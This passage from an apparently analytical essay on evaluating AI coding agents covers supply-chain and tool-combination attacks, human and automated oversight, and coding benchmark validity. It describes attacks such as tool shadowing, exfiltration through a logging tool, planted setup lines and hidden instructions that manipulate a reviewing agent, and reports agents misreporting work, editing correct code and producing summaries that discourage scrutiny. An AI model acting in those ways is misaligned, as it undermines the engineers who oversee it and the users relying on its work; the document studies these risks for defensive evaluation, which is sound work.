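An evaluator can test for both risks by experiment. If replacing the suspect component with a clean copy stops the harm, the harm depended on the corruption. If the evaluator instead removes the skills one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and the harm stops in every case, it needed all of them.

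The infected TrojanPony skills show that a corrupted component can do harm alone. Sound components can also do harm when combined. Spera notes that the non-composition result is "not an artefact of adversarial design", and many agents in SCR-Bench's capability-flow test did harm by combining two bounded skills after a neutral request.

### Hard cases

In SCR-Bench's trust-transfer test, agents that otherwise almost never install a harmful skill usually install it once a review skill has endorsed it. The harmful skill is a supply-chain threat even if the review skill is sound. Whether there is also combination risk depends on which harm the evaluator counts. Installation usually requires the endorsement, but once installed, the harmful skill can do its damage alone. SCR-Bench counts installations, so its trust-transfer score reflects both combination risk and supply-chain risk.

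This case also shows a weakness in the two-by-two table, since neither of its questions covers mistakes about authority. Xie and colleagues describe the agent's mistake as moving from "this skill looks reviewed" to "installing it is legitimate". The agent would be making the same mistake if the endorsement came from a web page, but the number of components would fall to one.

A sound tool with a bad dependency is easier to classify. Yang and colleagues explain that package managers can run a dependency's code during installation, before the agent has used the tool. The dependency would still cause the harm without the tool, so this is a supply-chain threat rather than a combination risk.

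When an agent uses several servers, one malicious server can affect how it uses the others. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes two such attacks, which belong in different cells. In tool shadowing, a malicious server registers a tool under the name of a legitimate one and intercepts its calls, so the malicious server alone is enough for the attack. In exfiltration via logging, a malicious tool gets the agent to send sensitive data through a separate logging tool. This attack needs both tools, and someone inspecting only the logging tool might find nothing wrong.

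A harmful chain can happen without an attacker. Acharya and Gupta's list includes context bleed, in which information from one server stays in the model's context and the agent inadvertently includes it in a request to another. But their table assigns an attacker to every entry, and they define capability chaining as something an attacker does. If the billing agent posts the configuration file on a forum by mistake, the key leaks, but a count of attacks will not include the incident.

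Yang and colleagues' taxonomy has the opposite problem, because it counts some accidents as supply-chain threats. Its invocation phase covers harm even when the tool is legitimate, and some of the evidence they cite concerns agents that misjudge the effects of valid calls and irreversibly delete data. If nobody tampered with the tool or anything the agent read, checking suppliers would not have prevented the deletion.

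### The remedies differ

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends protecting the supply chain with signed files whose origin can be verified and with software bills of materials, which list a system's components. Acharya and Gupta propose verifying a tool's origin before every call. Each server would publish a signed record containing the tool's version and fingerprints of its definition and dependencies. The agent's software would check the signature, compare the definition with the one the user approved, make sure the version had not been rolled back, and compare the dependencies with known good ones.

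The billing agent's two genuine skills would pass all these checks, and the agent could still post the configuration file on the forum. To address this, Acharya and Gupta propose a composition policy that allows, denies or flags the use of one tool after another within a run. A ban on sending after reading would stop the post. But the policy doesn't show whether a component is genuine, so it would not detect a date library that steals passwords by itself. It would also miss an agent that saved the key in its notes on Monday and sent it on Tuesday, because those are separate runs.

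Combination risk and supply-chain risk need different defenses, which is the best reason to score them separately. A firm whose agents mostly fail supply-chain tests should spend more on verification, and one whose agents mostly fail combination tests should spend more on separating capabilities.

The remedies overlap in what they prevent. If the date library has no network access, it can read a password but not send it anywhere, so isolation limits the damage without revealing the theft. Acharya and Gupta also propose labelling each piece of data with its source and blocking it from any server not cleared to receive it. That would keep the configuration file from leaking, whether through an attack or a mistake, so a firm relying on this check alone would have less use for separate scores. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to track data in fine detail through a language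 model, which transforms what it reads.

Most of this case for separation rests on argument rather than measurement. Acharya and Gupta have not built their system, and they describe its 91% coverage (21 of 23 attack types) as theoretical. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the argument a more formal basis. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including tool execution and the wider ecosystem of packages and servers. It proves that a defence that reads only one layer adds nothing against an attack confined to another if the two layers have nothing in common, because the attack changes nothing the defence can read.

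That conclusion assumes that the layers are fully separate, and skills weaken that assumption. A skill is a package in the ecosystem, but its text also enters the model's context during the task, so a scan of the package could find an instruction that takes effect later. Chu's layers also don't match the two constructs here, since none of them is specific to combinations.

The best measurements come from CompoSkill's scanner tests, in which at least half of the harmful chains passed checks on individual skills. The scanners looked for suspicious content but did not verify origin, so the result supports the argument only indirectly. A direct test would apply origin checks and capability isolation, separately and together, to the same attacks and accidents.

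### The case for one taxonomy

Several recent frameworks cover both problems in one taxonomy. Acharya and Gupta list capability chaining alongside supply-chain compromise. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies. They labelled threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates and the type of agent system in which researchers have tested it, allowing several labels of each type per threat. They argue that an attack may enter in one place and do harm in another, so classifying it by a single feature can hide the path between the two places.

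The billing run supports this argument. A combination test that used only sound components would not include the planted line, and a supply-chain test that gave the agent only one skill would probably not produce the leak. Attackers have strong reason to exploit both risks together.

Risks that share a taxonomy can still be scored separately. Baek and colleagues' labels do not record the order of events or their causes, so they can't show which part of an attack a remedy should target. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a unified testing framework from the Chinese company Tencent that still uses different detection methods for different layers. A version number may be enough to identify a server with a known flaw, but measuring how often jailbreaks succeed against a model takes many attempts.

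Chu gives an example of how a shared label can mislead. In one incident, an MCP server for the mail service Postmark leaked messages through blind copies. In another, a project file could make GitHub's coding assistant run an attacker's code. A widely used list from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, puts both under insecure plug-in design, but Chu recommends verifying the list of components in the Postmark case and sandboxing tool outputs in the GitHub case. The classification is Chu's own and does not test either remedy.

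A firm can score the two problems separately and still test them together. For example, an evaluator could vary both the setup notes and the installed skills, with 200 runs in each condition.

| | Request-sending skill only | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Clean setup notes | 2 leaks (1%) | 6 leaks (3%) |
| Planted line | 8 leaks (4%) | 40 leaks (20%) |

Adding the separate effects of the planted line (3 points) and the file-reading skill (2 points) to the 1% baseline gives 6%. The observed rate is 20%, which is 14 points higher, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so testing each one separately would have seriously underestimated the danger.

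Removing either the planted line or the file-reading skill would cut the leak rate to 3% or 4%, so a firm facing only this attack could choose whichever remedy was cheaper. Two scores are needed for the other cases, in which sound skills cause harm together or a corrupted component causes harm alone, because in each case only one of the remedies addresses the cause.

### A test across many models

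The experiment with the setup notes shows how the two problems interact in one agent. It doesn't show whether models prone to one are also prone to the other. If they are, a developer choosing a model could run one test and skip the other.

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod table can test whether combination scores and supply-chain scores measure different risks. Each model would get both scores from each of two methods. The combination tasks would use only sound components, and each supply-chain task would contain one corrupted component that could cause the harm on its own. The tasks would have to exclude overlapping cases such as trust transfer, because counting the same runs towards both scores would in itself make the scores correlate.

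The methods should differ as much as possible. One could use short scripted tasks and a program that inspects the sandbox after each run. The other could use long tasks written by a different team, in a different harness, with people reading the logs. The difference matters because, in Desai and colleagues' data, gender-bias and race-bias scores from the same benchmark ranked models more similarly than gender-bias scores from different benchmarks did.

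The correlations in this table are invented to show three possible outcomes.

| Scores compared | Two separate weaknesses | One shared weakness | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different methods | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Different constructs, same method | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Different constructs, different methods | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Evidence that combination risk and supply-chain risk are two separate weaknesses would support scoring them separately. The evidence would be that measures of the same construct agree even when their methods differ, and agree more than measures of different constructs that share a method. Campbell and Fiske require both. They also check whether the constructs relate to each other in the same way under every method, but that check needs at least three constructs.

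If the results showed one shared weakness, a single score would be enough to rank models, but correlations could not support a unified score beyond that use. The developer would still need both kinds of remedy, because a model can be prone to two problems with different causes. General ability might also explain the agreement between scores. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability in their comparisons, and they suggest removing the main dimension that all the scores share before comparing what remains.

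The method-dominated pattern would mean that neither test had isolated its construct. Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

We cannot fill in the table from published results. Of the three MCP benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compare, none covers supply-chain compromise and two partly cover capability chaining. SCR-Bench and SkillSafetyBench have at least three models in common (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7), but a handful is far too few. Even with 20 models, the difference between correlations of 0.70 and 0.35 is only about 1.5 standard errors, if we treat the two as independent. With 50 models it is about 2.4. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models, so 50 is feasible, although long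 agent tasks cost much more to run than the single exchanges they used. The tasks would also have to be hard enough that the models' scores differ.

Two constructs and two methods are enough for these comparisons but not for estimating how much each method contributes to a score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual statistical model as

x = Lf + e

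where x is a list of observed scores, f the hidden factors behind them, L the strength of each link between factor and score, and e the error. To separate construct from method, each of the four scores needs a link to its construct and another to its method. That makes eight unknowns, and the correlation between the two constructs is a ninth. Four scores have only six correlations among them, so the data cannot determine all nine.

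Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's approach with latent correlations, which allow for measurement error, but an evaluator would need more data to fit this model. Adding a third construct, such as refusing harmful requests, and a third method would give nine scores, with 36 correlations for estimating 21 unknowns. The evaluator would then have to build and run nine sets of tests instead of four.

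## Human oversight as part of what is tested

In the specification for the billing run, the harness approved every code change automatically. That keeps a test simple, but in a working firm an engineer approves the change and so partly determines whether a defect reaches customers. An evaluator who includes people in a test has to decide what purpose they serve in it.

### Three roles for a person

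A person in a benchmark can do the measuring, be part of the system being tested, or be what is measured. An engineer in any of these roles might read a faulty code change and miss the fault.

- As an instrument, the engineer is a judge who labels changes so that the benchmark can score the agent. The benchmark now contains a wrong label, which the evaluator should find and correct.
- As part of the system, the engineer is an approver, and the test measures what the agent and the engineer produce together. The score is correct, because the two of them really did let a fault through.
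- As the object of measurement, the engineer receives the score, and the miss counts against them. The evaluator has to know about the fault independently, usually from having planted it.

If two judges disagree about a change, one of the labels is wrong or the criterion is unclear, whereas two overseers may disagree simply because one is better at the job.

When a person approves the agent's steps, the result applies to that kind of person as well as to that agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore define the system under test as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the task. The approver may be someone else acting for U. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

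### The agent's share of the work

An overseer can correct only what they get to see. In the billing run, the approval screen showed the code change but not the leak, so the most careful engineer in the firm would have approved it. A simple formula separates the two contributions:

p = s × d

Here p is the probability that the overseer stops a defect, s the probability that the agent presents it in a form the overseer can check, and d the probability that the overseer then catches it. If s is 0.7 and d is 0.6, the overseer stops 42% of defects. Training the engineer raises only d, so it would not have helped the engineer stop the leak, because s was zero.

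Human oversight depends partly on the agent asking when it should. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 engineers who use coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones. The team's own agent, Hedwig, learns when to ask from a developer's past approvals and refusals.

The test of Hedwig used two small coding tasks with 11 write operations in total. The developers were simulated, and a language model labelled which operations called for a question. For a cautious developer, four did. Hedwig asked six questions and covered all four operations (recall 1.00, precision 0.67). Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked two questions, both of them needed (recall 0.50, precision 1.00). For a permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked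 none.

The test has only four required questions, each worth 25 points of recall, so it illustrates a scoring method more than it ranks the two agents. Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed question does more harm than an extra one, which takes the developer two seconds. But extra questions may become more harmful as their number grows, because people who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them.

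The agent should also report truthfully on what it did. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest giving the agent a task it cannot finish, such as summarising a file the tester has deleted, and recording whether it reports the failure.

Finally, the agent should leave evidence that someone else can check. If it claims that all tests pass, for example, it should save the test command and its output as evidence. An evaluator could measure the share of claims in the agent's final report that are supported by saved records.

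The overseer's competence is harder to score, because some tests cover parts of the job but no established test covers all of it. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring people's competence with AI and found no validated test of the whole job of supervising an agent, which includes limiting its permissions, recovering from a bad state and demanding evidence before closing a task.

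Self-ratings are a poor substitute for testing people. Verí pooled three studies that compared self-rated AI literacy with scores on a knowledge test, and found a correlation of .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156). In two of the studies, the knowledge test correlated at .58 and .59 with another knowledge test but at only .04 and .05 with the self-ratings. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two knowledge tests show convergent validity, and the self-ratings apparently measure something else. All three studies come from one research programme, and they tested knowledge of AI rather than skill at supervising it.

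### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act defines human oversight for high-risk AI systems. A coding agent that maintains billing software is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the article still usefully lists what oversight involves. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret outputs, disregard, override or reverse them, and intervene. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) add the ability to understand the system's limitations, which they trace to paragraph 4(a).

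An evaluator could score most of these demands. The scores in this table are suggestions and do not come from the Act.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible score |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | How well the overseer predicts which tasks the agent will fail |
| Monitor for anomalies | Share of planted defects noticed, and share of sound work wrongly flagged |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Drop in the overseer's accuracy when the agent recommends a wrong answer, compared with no recommendation |
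| Interpret outputs | Share of questions answered correctly about a result, such as what a passing check leaves untested |
| Intervene | Share of harmful actions stopped before they take effect |
| Disregard, override or reverse | Share of noticed errors that the overseer then corrects |

These demands concern what people can do, while several of the scores record what they actually do. This resembles the difference between capability and propensity. An engineer with a working stop button can intervene, and a lawyer might accept the button as evidence of compliance, but an engineer who never looks at the log will never press it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. The Act also sets no pass mark, so a measured detection rate of 60% would not show whether a firm complies.

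### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that measures people's oversight of a coding agent. The 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with the agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first solutions so that each participant received two correct ones, two with a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks.

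Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the final solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight, and the results for silent defects show that they can differ widely. One of the 72 silent-defect tasks produced no usable data.

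| Kind of oversight | What it means | Result on 71 silent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Average confidence of 4.13 out of 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to seek or assess evidence | At least one check beyond the required one in 65 tasks (92%) |
| Effective | Whether they found the defect and fixed it | 28 defects resolved (39%) |

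Counting each task separately, 34 of the 43 people who handed in a defective solution had rated their confidence at 4 or 5. A firm that surveyed its engineers or counted their checks would wrongly conclude that oversight was working well.

Detection varied enormously between tasks, while confidence hardly moved.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that are merely back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
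| Build class attendance lists | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
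| Total up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The overall rate of 39% is therefore an average over six particular defects. The first two alone would have given a rate of 17%, and the last two alone 63%.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each of the 43 failures occurred. In 6, the participant relied on the required check alone. In 23, they made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, their own test exposed the defect, but they misread the result. In the last 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

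In the task on members' bills, a useful test is to enter a charge followed by an equal refund. The balance should then be zero, so the test exposes the fault immediately. Rerunning the supplied example may not expose it, even after many attempts.

Participants rated their thoroughness higher when they resolved the defect (4.14 on average) than when they missed it (3.49). The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they resolved. A self-rating can therefore help someone notice when they are being careless. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not do more checking than others, so a team can't use the ratings to identify its careless members.

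Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. This doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects, because part of the gap must come from the time spent on the repair itself. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable signal.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before (91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but more of the checks addressed a real requirement. One participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions", which people would not normally have reason to suspect at work. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to everyday review, although four of every six solutions in the test were faulty.

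Whatever made participants more careful may also wear off quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The three skill groups contain 6, 23 and 7 people, so the percentages are rough. Still, a team score for "the agent with human review" could change a good deal if the firm used different reviewers.

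### Scoring a reviewer

A benchmark that scores overseers on how many defects they detect should also measure how often they reject correct solutions, because someone who rejects everything detects every defect. The published results of the 36-participant study don't include this false-alarm rate.

Suppose an agent submits 200 changes, of which 10 are defective. A reviewer stops 25 of them.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it |
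|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 6 | 4 |
| Sound changes | 19 | 171 |

The detection rate is 6/10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is 19/190, or 10%. The reviewer reduces the share of defective changes among those that customers receive from 5% to 2.3% (4 of 175).

By contrast, a reviewer who approves everything detects no defects and raises no false alarms, so their review has no effect. But if a compliance form has a box for "human approval", that box is ticked for every change that goes out, and the form records full oversight for both reviewers.

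Plain accuracy is even more misleading, because the second reviewer scores higher on it. The first reviewer made the right decision on 6 + 171 = 177 changes, or 88.5%, while the second, who approves everything, was right on 190, or 95%. Defects are rare, so approving a change is nearly always correct. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate avoids this problem. The first reviewer then scores 50 points, while a reviewer who approves everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss scores zero on average.

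The first reviewer stops six defects but also 19 sound changes. Review is therefore worthwhile only if letting a defect through does more than about three times as much harm as stopping a sound change (19/6 ≈ 3.2), before counting the time that review takes. The four missed defects might also be the serious ones, since neither rate measures severity.

Ten defects are too few for a precise estimate. The standard error on the 60% is about 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 96 defective changes. At a defect rate of 5%, the firm would have to follow roughly 1,900 changes and discover every defect the reviewer missed. The firm can avoid both problems by planting known errors in the agent's output, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as one of several checks on overseers. The planted errors must resemble real ones and be rare enough that reviewers don't start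 hunting for them. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove any that reviewers approve.

### Oversight that happens before the review

An experiment on finished code covers only part of what overseers do. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The results, published in June 2026, describe four forms of oversight work.

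- A priori control takes place before the task. Developers write standing instructions, or list files that the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent and dividing the work into pieces small enough to test. One developer writes the crucial lines personally when the agent's plan keeps missing the point.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in. The developers rarely did this, and one said that an agent doesn't get back on track after a correction, so it is better to stop it and start again.
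- Post hoc review means checking the finished work, and the developers talked about it more than any other form.

The first two forms reduce the number of defects the agent introduces, while the last two catch the defects that remain. If an engineer's careful instructions cut the agent's defects from 20 to 10 in 200 changes, a detection rate will not show the improvement. The engineer may even appear to get worse, because the remaining defects are probably harder to spot. To measure this benefit, a benchmark would have to let overseers configure the agent and plan with it, then count the defects left at the end.

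The interviews also revealed four shortcuts that developers take when they review. They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, take passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, skim outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trust the agent on unfamiliar work, such as code that uses a library they don't know. One developer runs the same prompt on two agents and feels safer when they agree.

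Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could read. They may be right, but their interviews can't show how often a shortcut fails. The experiment with silent defects does show this for the second shortcut. Every silent defect passed the checks, so a participant who relied on the checks alone would have accepted all of them.

Developers' oversight also varied with the stakes. One developer approves "every single line" in serious projects, and another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Either habit can be reasonable, so a benchmark of oversight should tell participants what the consequences of a missed defect would be. In the 36-participant study, at least one person put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

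Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the interviewers, and most belonged to well-resourced firms. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch the agents work. The four forms are a good list of what to look for, but the interviews can't establish how common each one is.

### Finding the decisions worth checking

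People can't read everything an agent does, so a second program might pick out what deserves their attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test such programs, which they call monitors (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, October 2026). Each monitor is a language model that reads an agent's work, identifies consequential decisions for the user to verify and points to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

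- SpecGAP removes several conditions from a task document, such as how to score unanswered questions. The finished code still follows the missing rules. The monitor has to notice that the code makes choices the document no longer specifies.
- SilentSwap leaves the document alone and makes five changes to the code that contradict it, while the existing tests still pass. One example replaces an exact comparison of answers with a comparison of their meaning.
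- FeedbackTrace uses recordings of real programming sessions in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The recording stops before the objection, and the monitor has to identify the decision that provoked it.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original code or session record, and then with the same material arranged by their own method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). Without using a language model, EBG groups evidence by activity, links related activities, and shows the monitor the parts relevant to the task. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the published scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

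| Part | What the score measures | Original material | With EBG | Best model with EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing conditions | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 (Kimi K3) |
| SilentSwap | Explaining how the behaviour changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 (Kimi K3) |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 (GLM-5.3) |

EBG helped more with finding evidence than with understanding it. On SilentSwap, the average score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.41 to 0.56, while the score for explaining the change rose by only 0.03. People also had trouble understanding evidence in the silent-defect experiment, where five participants produced the decisive evidence but misread it.

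Human reviewers checked this benchmark's reference answers and reached final agreement on 92.4% of the SpecGAP conditions, 93.6% of the SilentSwap changes and 93 of the 100 FeedbackTrace sessions. Language models had drafted much of what the reviewers checked, so some of this agreement may come from reviewers accepting a plausible draft. Two language models graded the answers in the table, and one, GLM-5.2, is an earlier version of a model under test.

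FeedbackTrace has a more basic limitation. Its reference answers come from users' objections, and users object only to what they notice. A monitor would get no credit for finding a worse decision that nobody noticed. The benchmark therefore measures how well a monitor matches what ordinary users notice, although a monitor is most valuable when it catches what they miss. SilentSwap doesn't have this problem, because its designers made the changes and know where they are.

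The scores also do not measure whether an engineer who reads the monitor's warnings makes better decisions. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which the coding agent Codex disclosed an important problem, such as validation data that had leaked into training, only when it had their review tool. These are illustrative examples with no comparison group of users. A direct test would repeat the silent-defect experiment and show the monitor's warnings to half the participants.

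### Whether people should review at all

Two position papers from 2026 make similar complaints about human approval but reach opposite conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues, writing in August, argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. An overseer has to follow a long, fast stream of actions and approve one request after another, and soon stops paying close attention. Over time, people who delegate the work also get out of practice and lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine becomes more capable.

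They add that the damage could feed back into the agents. If developers train a model on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model learns to produce confident, simplified summaries that further discourage scrutiny.

They report no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite is uneven. Research on automation in other fields supports the general mechanism, but for AI agents they rely mostly on users' own accounts and on the interview study of 17 developers, which one of them, Samir Passi, co-wrote. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which they call initial evidence.

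Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that oversight declines over time, which poor oversight at one moment doesn't establish. Participants in the silent-defect experiment had a low detection rate, but they improved within the session, and those with more experience of agents did no worse. That counts against the idea that using agents quickly ruins a person's ability to oversee them, though a single session can't reveal a loss of skill over months. Testing the claim would require planting defects of similar difficulty in the same people's work at intervals, with a comparison group that programs without agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose less frequent disagreement with the agent as one sign of decline, but this would not be enough by itself, since an overseer would also disagree less if the agent had improved.

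They recommend supporting the overseer by having people record their own view before they see the agent's, reserving approval requests for decisions that need judgement, rotating staff, and requiring some work without AI. They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This difference is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it isn't evidence that they will fail to adapt.

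In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus draws the other conclusion and proposes that independent agents do the reviewing, with people stepping in only when an agent is uncertain or the change is risky. Monperrus agrees that people who review an agent's code tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Agents also produce code faster than people can read it, so human review either delays everything or becomes a formality.

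The case rests on existing research showing that agents now solve more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source programs. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that language models write review comments comparable to those of trained people. Older studies of human review at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom catch deep errors in logic.

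The conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a repair that passes the tests, not whether it can notice a defect in a change that already passes them. SilentSwap comes closer to measuring the second skill, and the average monitor scored 0.44 there for explaining the changes. Writing a good comment is also different from catching the defect that matters. Human review is unreliable but has some value, since participants in the silent-defect experiment repaired 28 wrong solutions that had passed the automatic checks.

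Monperrus also acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and that an attacker can hide instructions in the code to manipulate the reviewer, a problem with no complete solution so far. Monperrus would use several different models and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. So the dispute is mainly about routine changes, despite the paper's title.

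Both sides need to know how many defects a person catches after an agent has already reviewed the change. Suppose a reviewing agent catches 6 of the 10 defects in the earlier example, as the human reviewer did. If both catch the same six, the person adds nothing. If the person's six include the four the agent missed, together they catch all ten. If their successes are independent, together they catch 84% on average (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and the person adds 2.4 of the 10. An experiment could measure this by giving the same planted defects to an agent, to people, and to people who have seen the agent's review. Neither paper reports this result, and it could easily differ between a change to a date format and a change to how the firm stores passwords.

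## What an agent's code is worth

Whether a review is worth an engineer's time depends partly on what the reviewed code is worth. "Coding value" has no agreed definition, so here it is a working term for what an agent's code is worth to the people who use and maintain it, minus the human work it causes.

Benchmark designers rarely define anything close to this. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the developers' own reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The team excluded one because its designers had published too little about it. Designers stated what they were measuring for only two of the other eight. For the remaining six, the team had to infer a label, such as "bug fixing capability", from the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate.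 Only one person read the papers, with help from a language model. Berndt and colleagues stress that a missing definition does not make a benchmark invalid. Without one, though, readers have to decide for themselves what a score of 80% is useful for.

Coding value could mean at least six things, and a change to the billing program could do well on any one of them and badly on another.

| Candidate | Usual measure | How a good result can still disappoint |
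|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Share of tasks on which the automatic tests pass | The new date format works only on the test page |
| Request fulfilled | Share of tasks on which the agent delivers what the user asked for | The code works but duplicates half the program |
| Change accepted | Share of changes that maintainers would merge | The change is a corrected spelling mistake |
| Price paid | What a client paid a person for the same job | Checking the work takes longer than doing it |
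| Time saved | Hours of human work with and without the agent | Nobody needed a second date format |
| Software people use and can maintain | Releases, users and the effort of later changes | |

### Tests passed

For each SWE-bench task, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before people fixed it. The benchmark then runs hidden tests. Some check the requested change, and others check that everything else still works. The score is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

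Passing the tests is already a stricter standard than finishing the job. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for faults.

| Model | Runs with a submitted change | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
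| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

The last column counts what Mehta calls silent semantic failures, in which nothing crashes and the agent submits a plausible but wrong change every time. A firm that monitored only whether its agents finished would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini passed the tests more often. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing, or to write a failing test first, hardly changed its pass rate. When Mehta gave the models bug reports for faults that were no longer in the code, they edited the correct code anyway in 60% to 90% of runs.

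These results rely on the benchmark's tests, which have problems of their own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, though people often quote it as if it described the whole benchmark.

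In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description never mentions. One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those described. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

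Those faults lower scores, but leaked answers raise them. OpenAI had one model question three others about the tasks, and each of the three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task didn't state and the software version that introduced it. Scores can therefore understate skill on some tasks and overstate it on others, and the total does not show which effect is larger.

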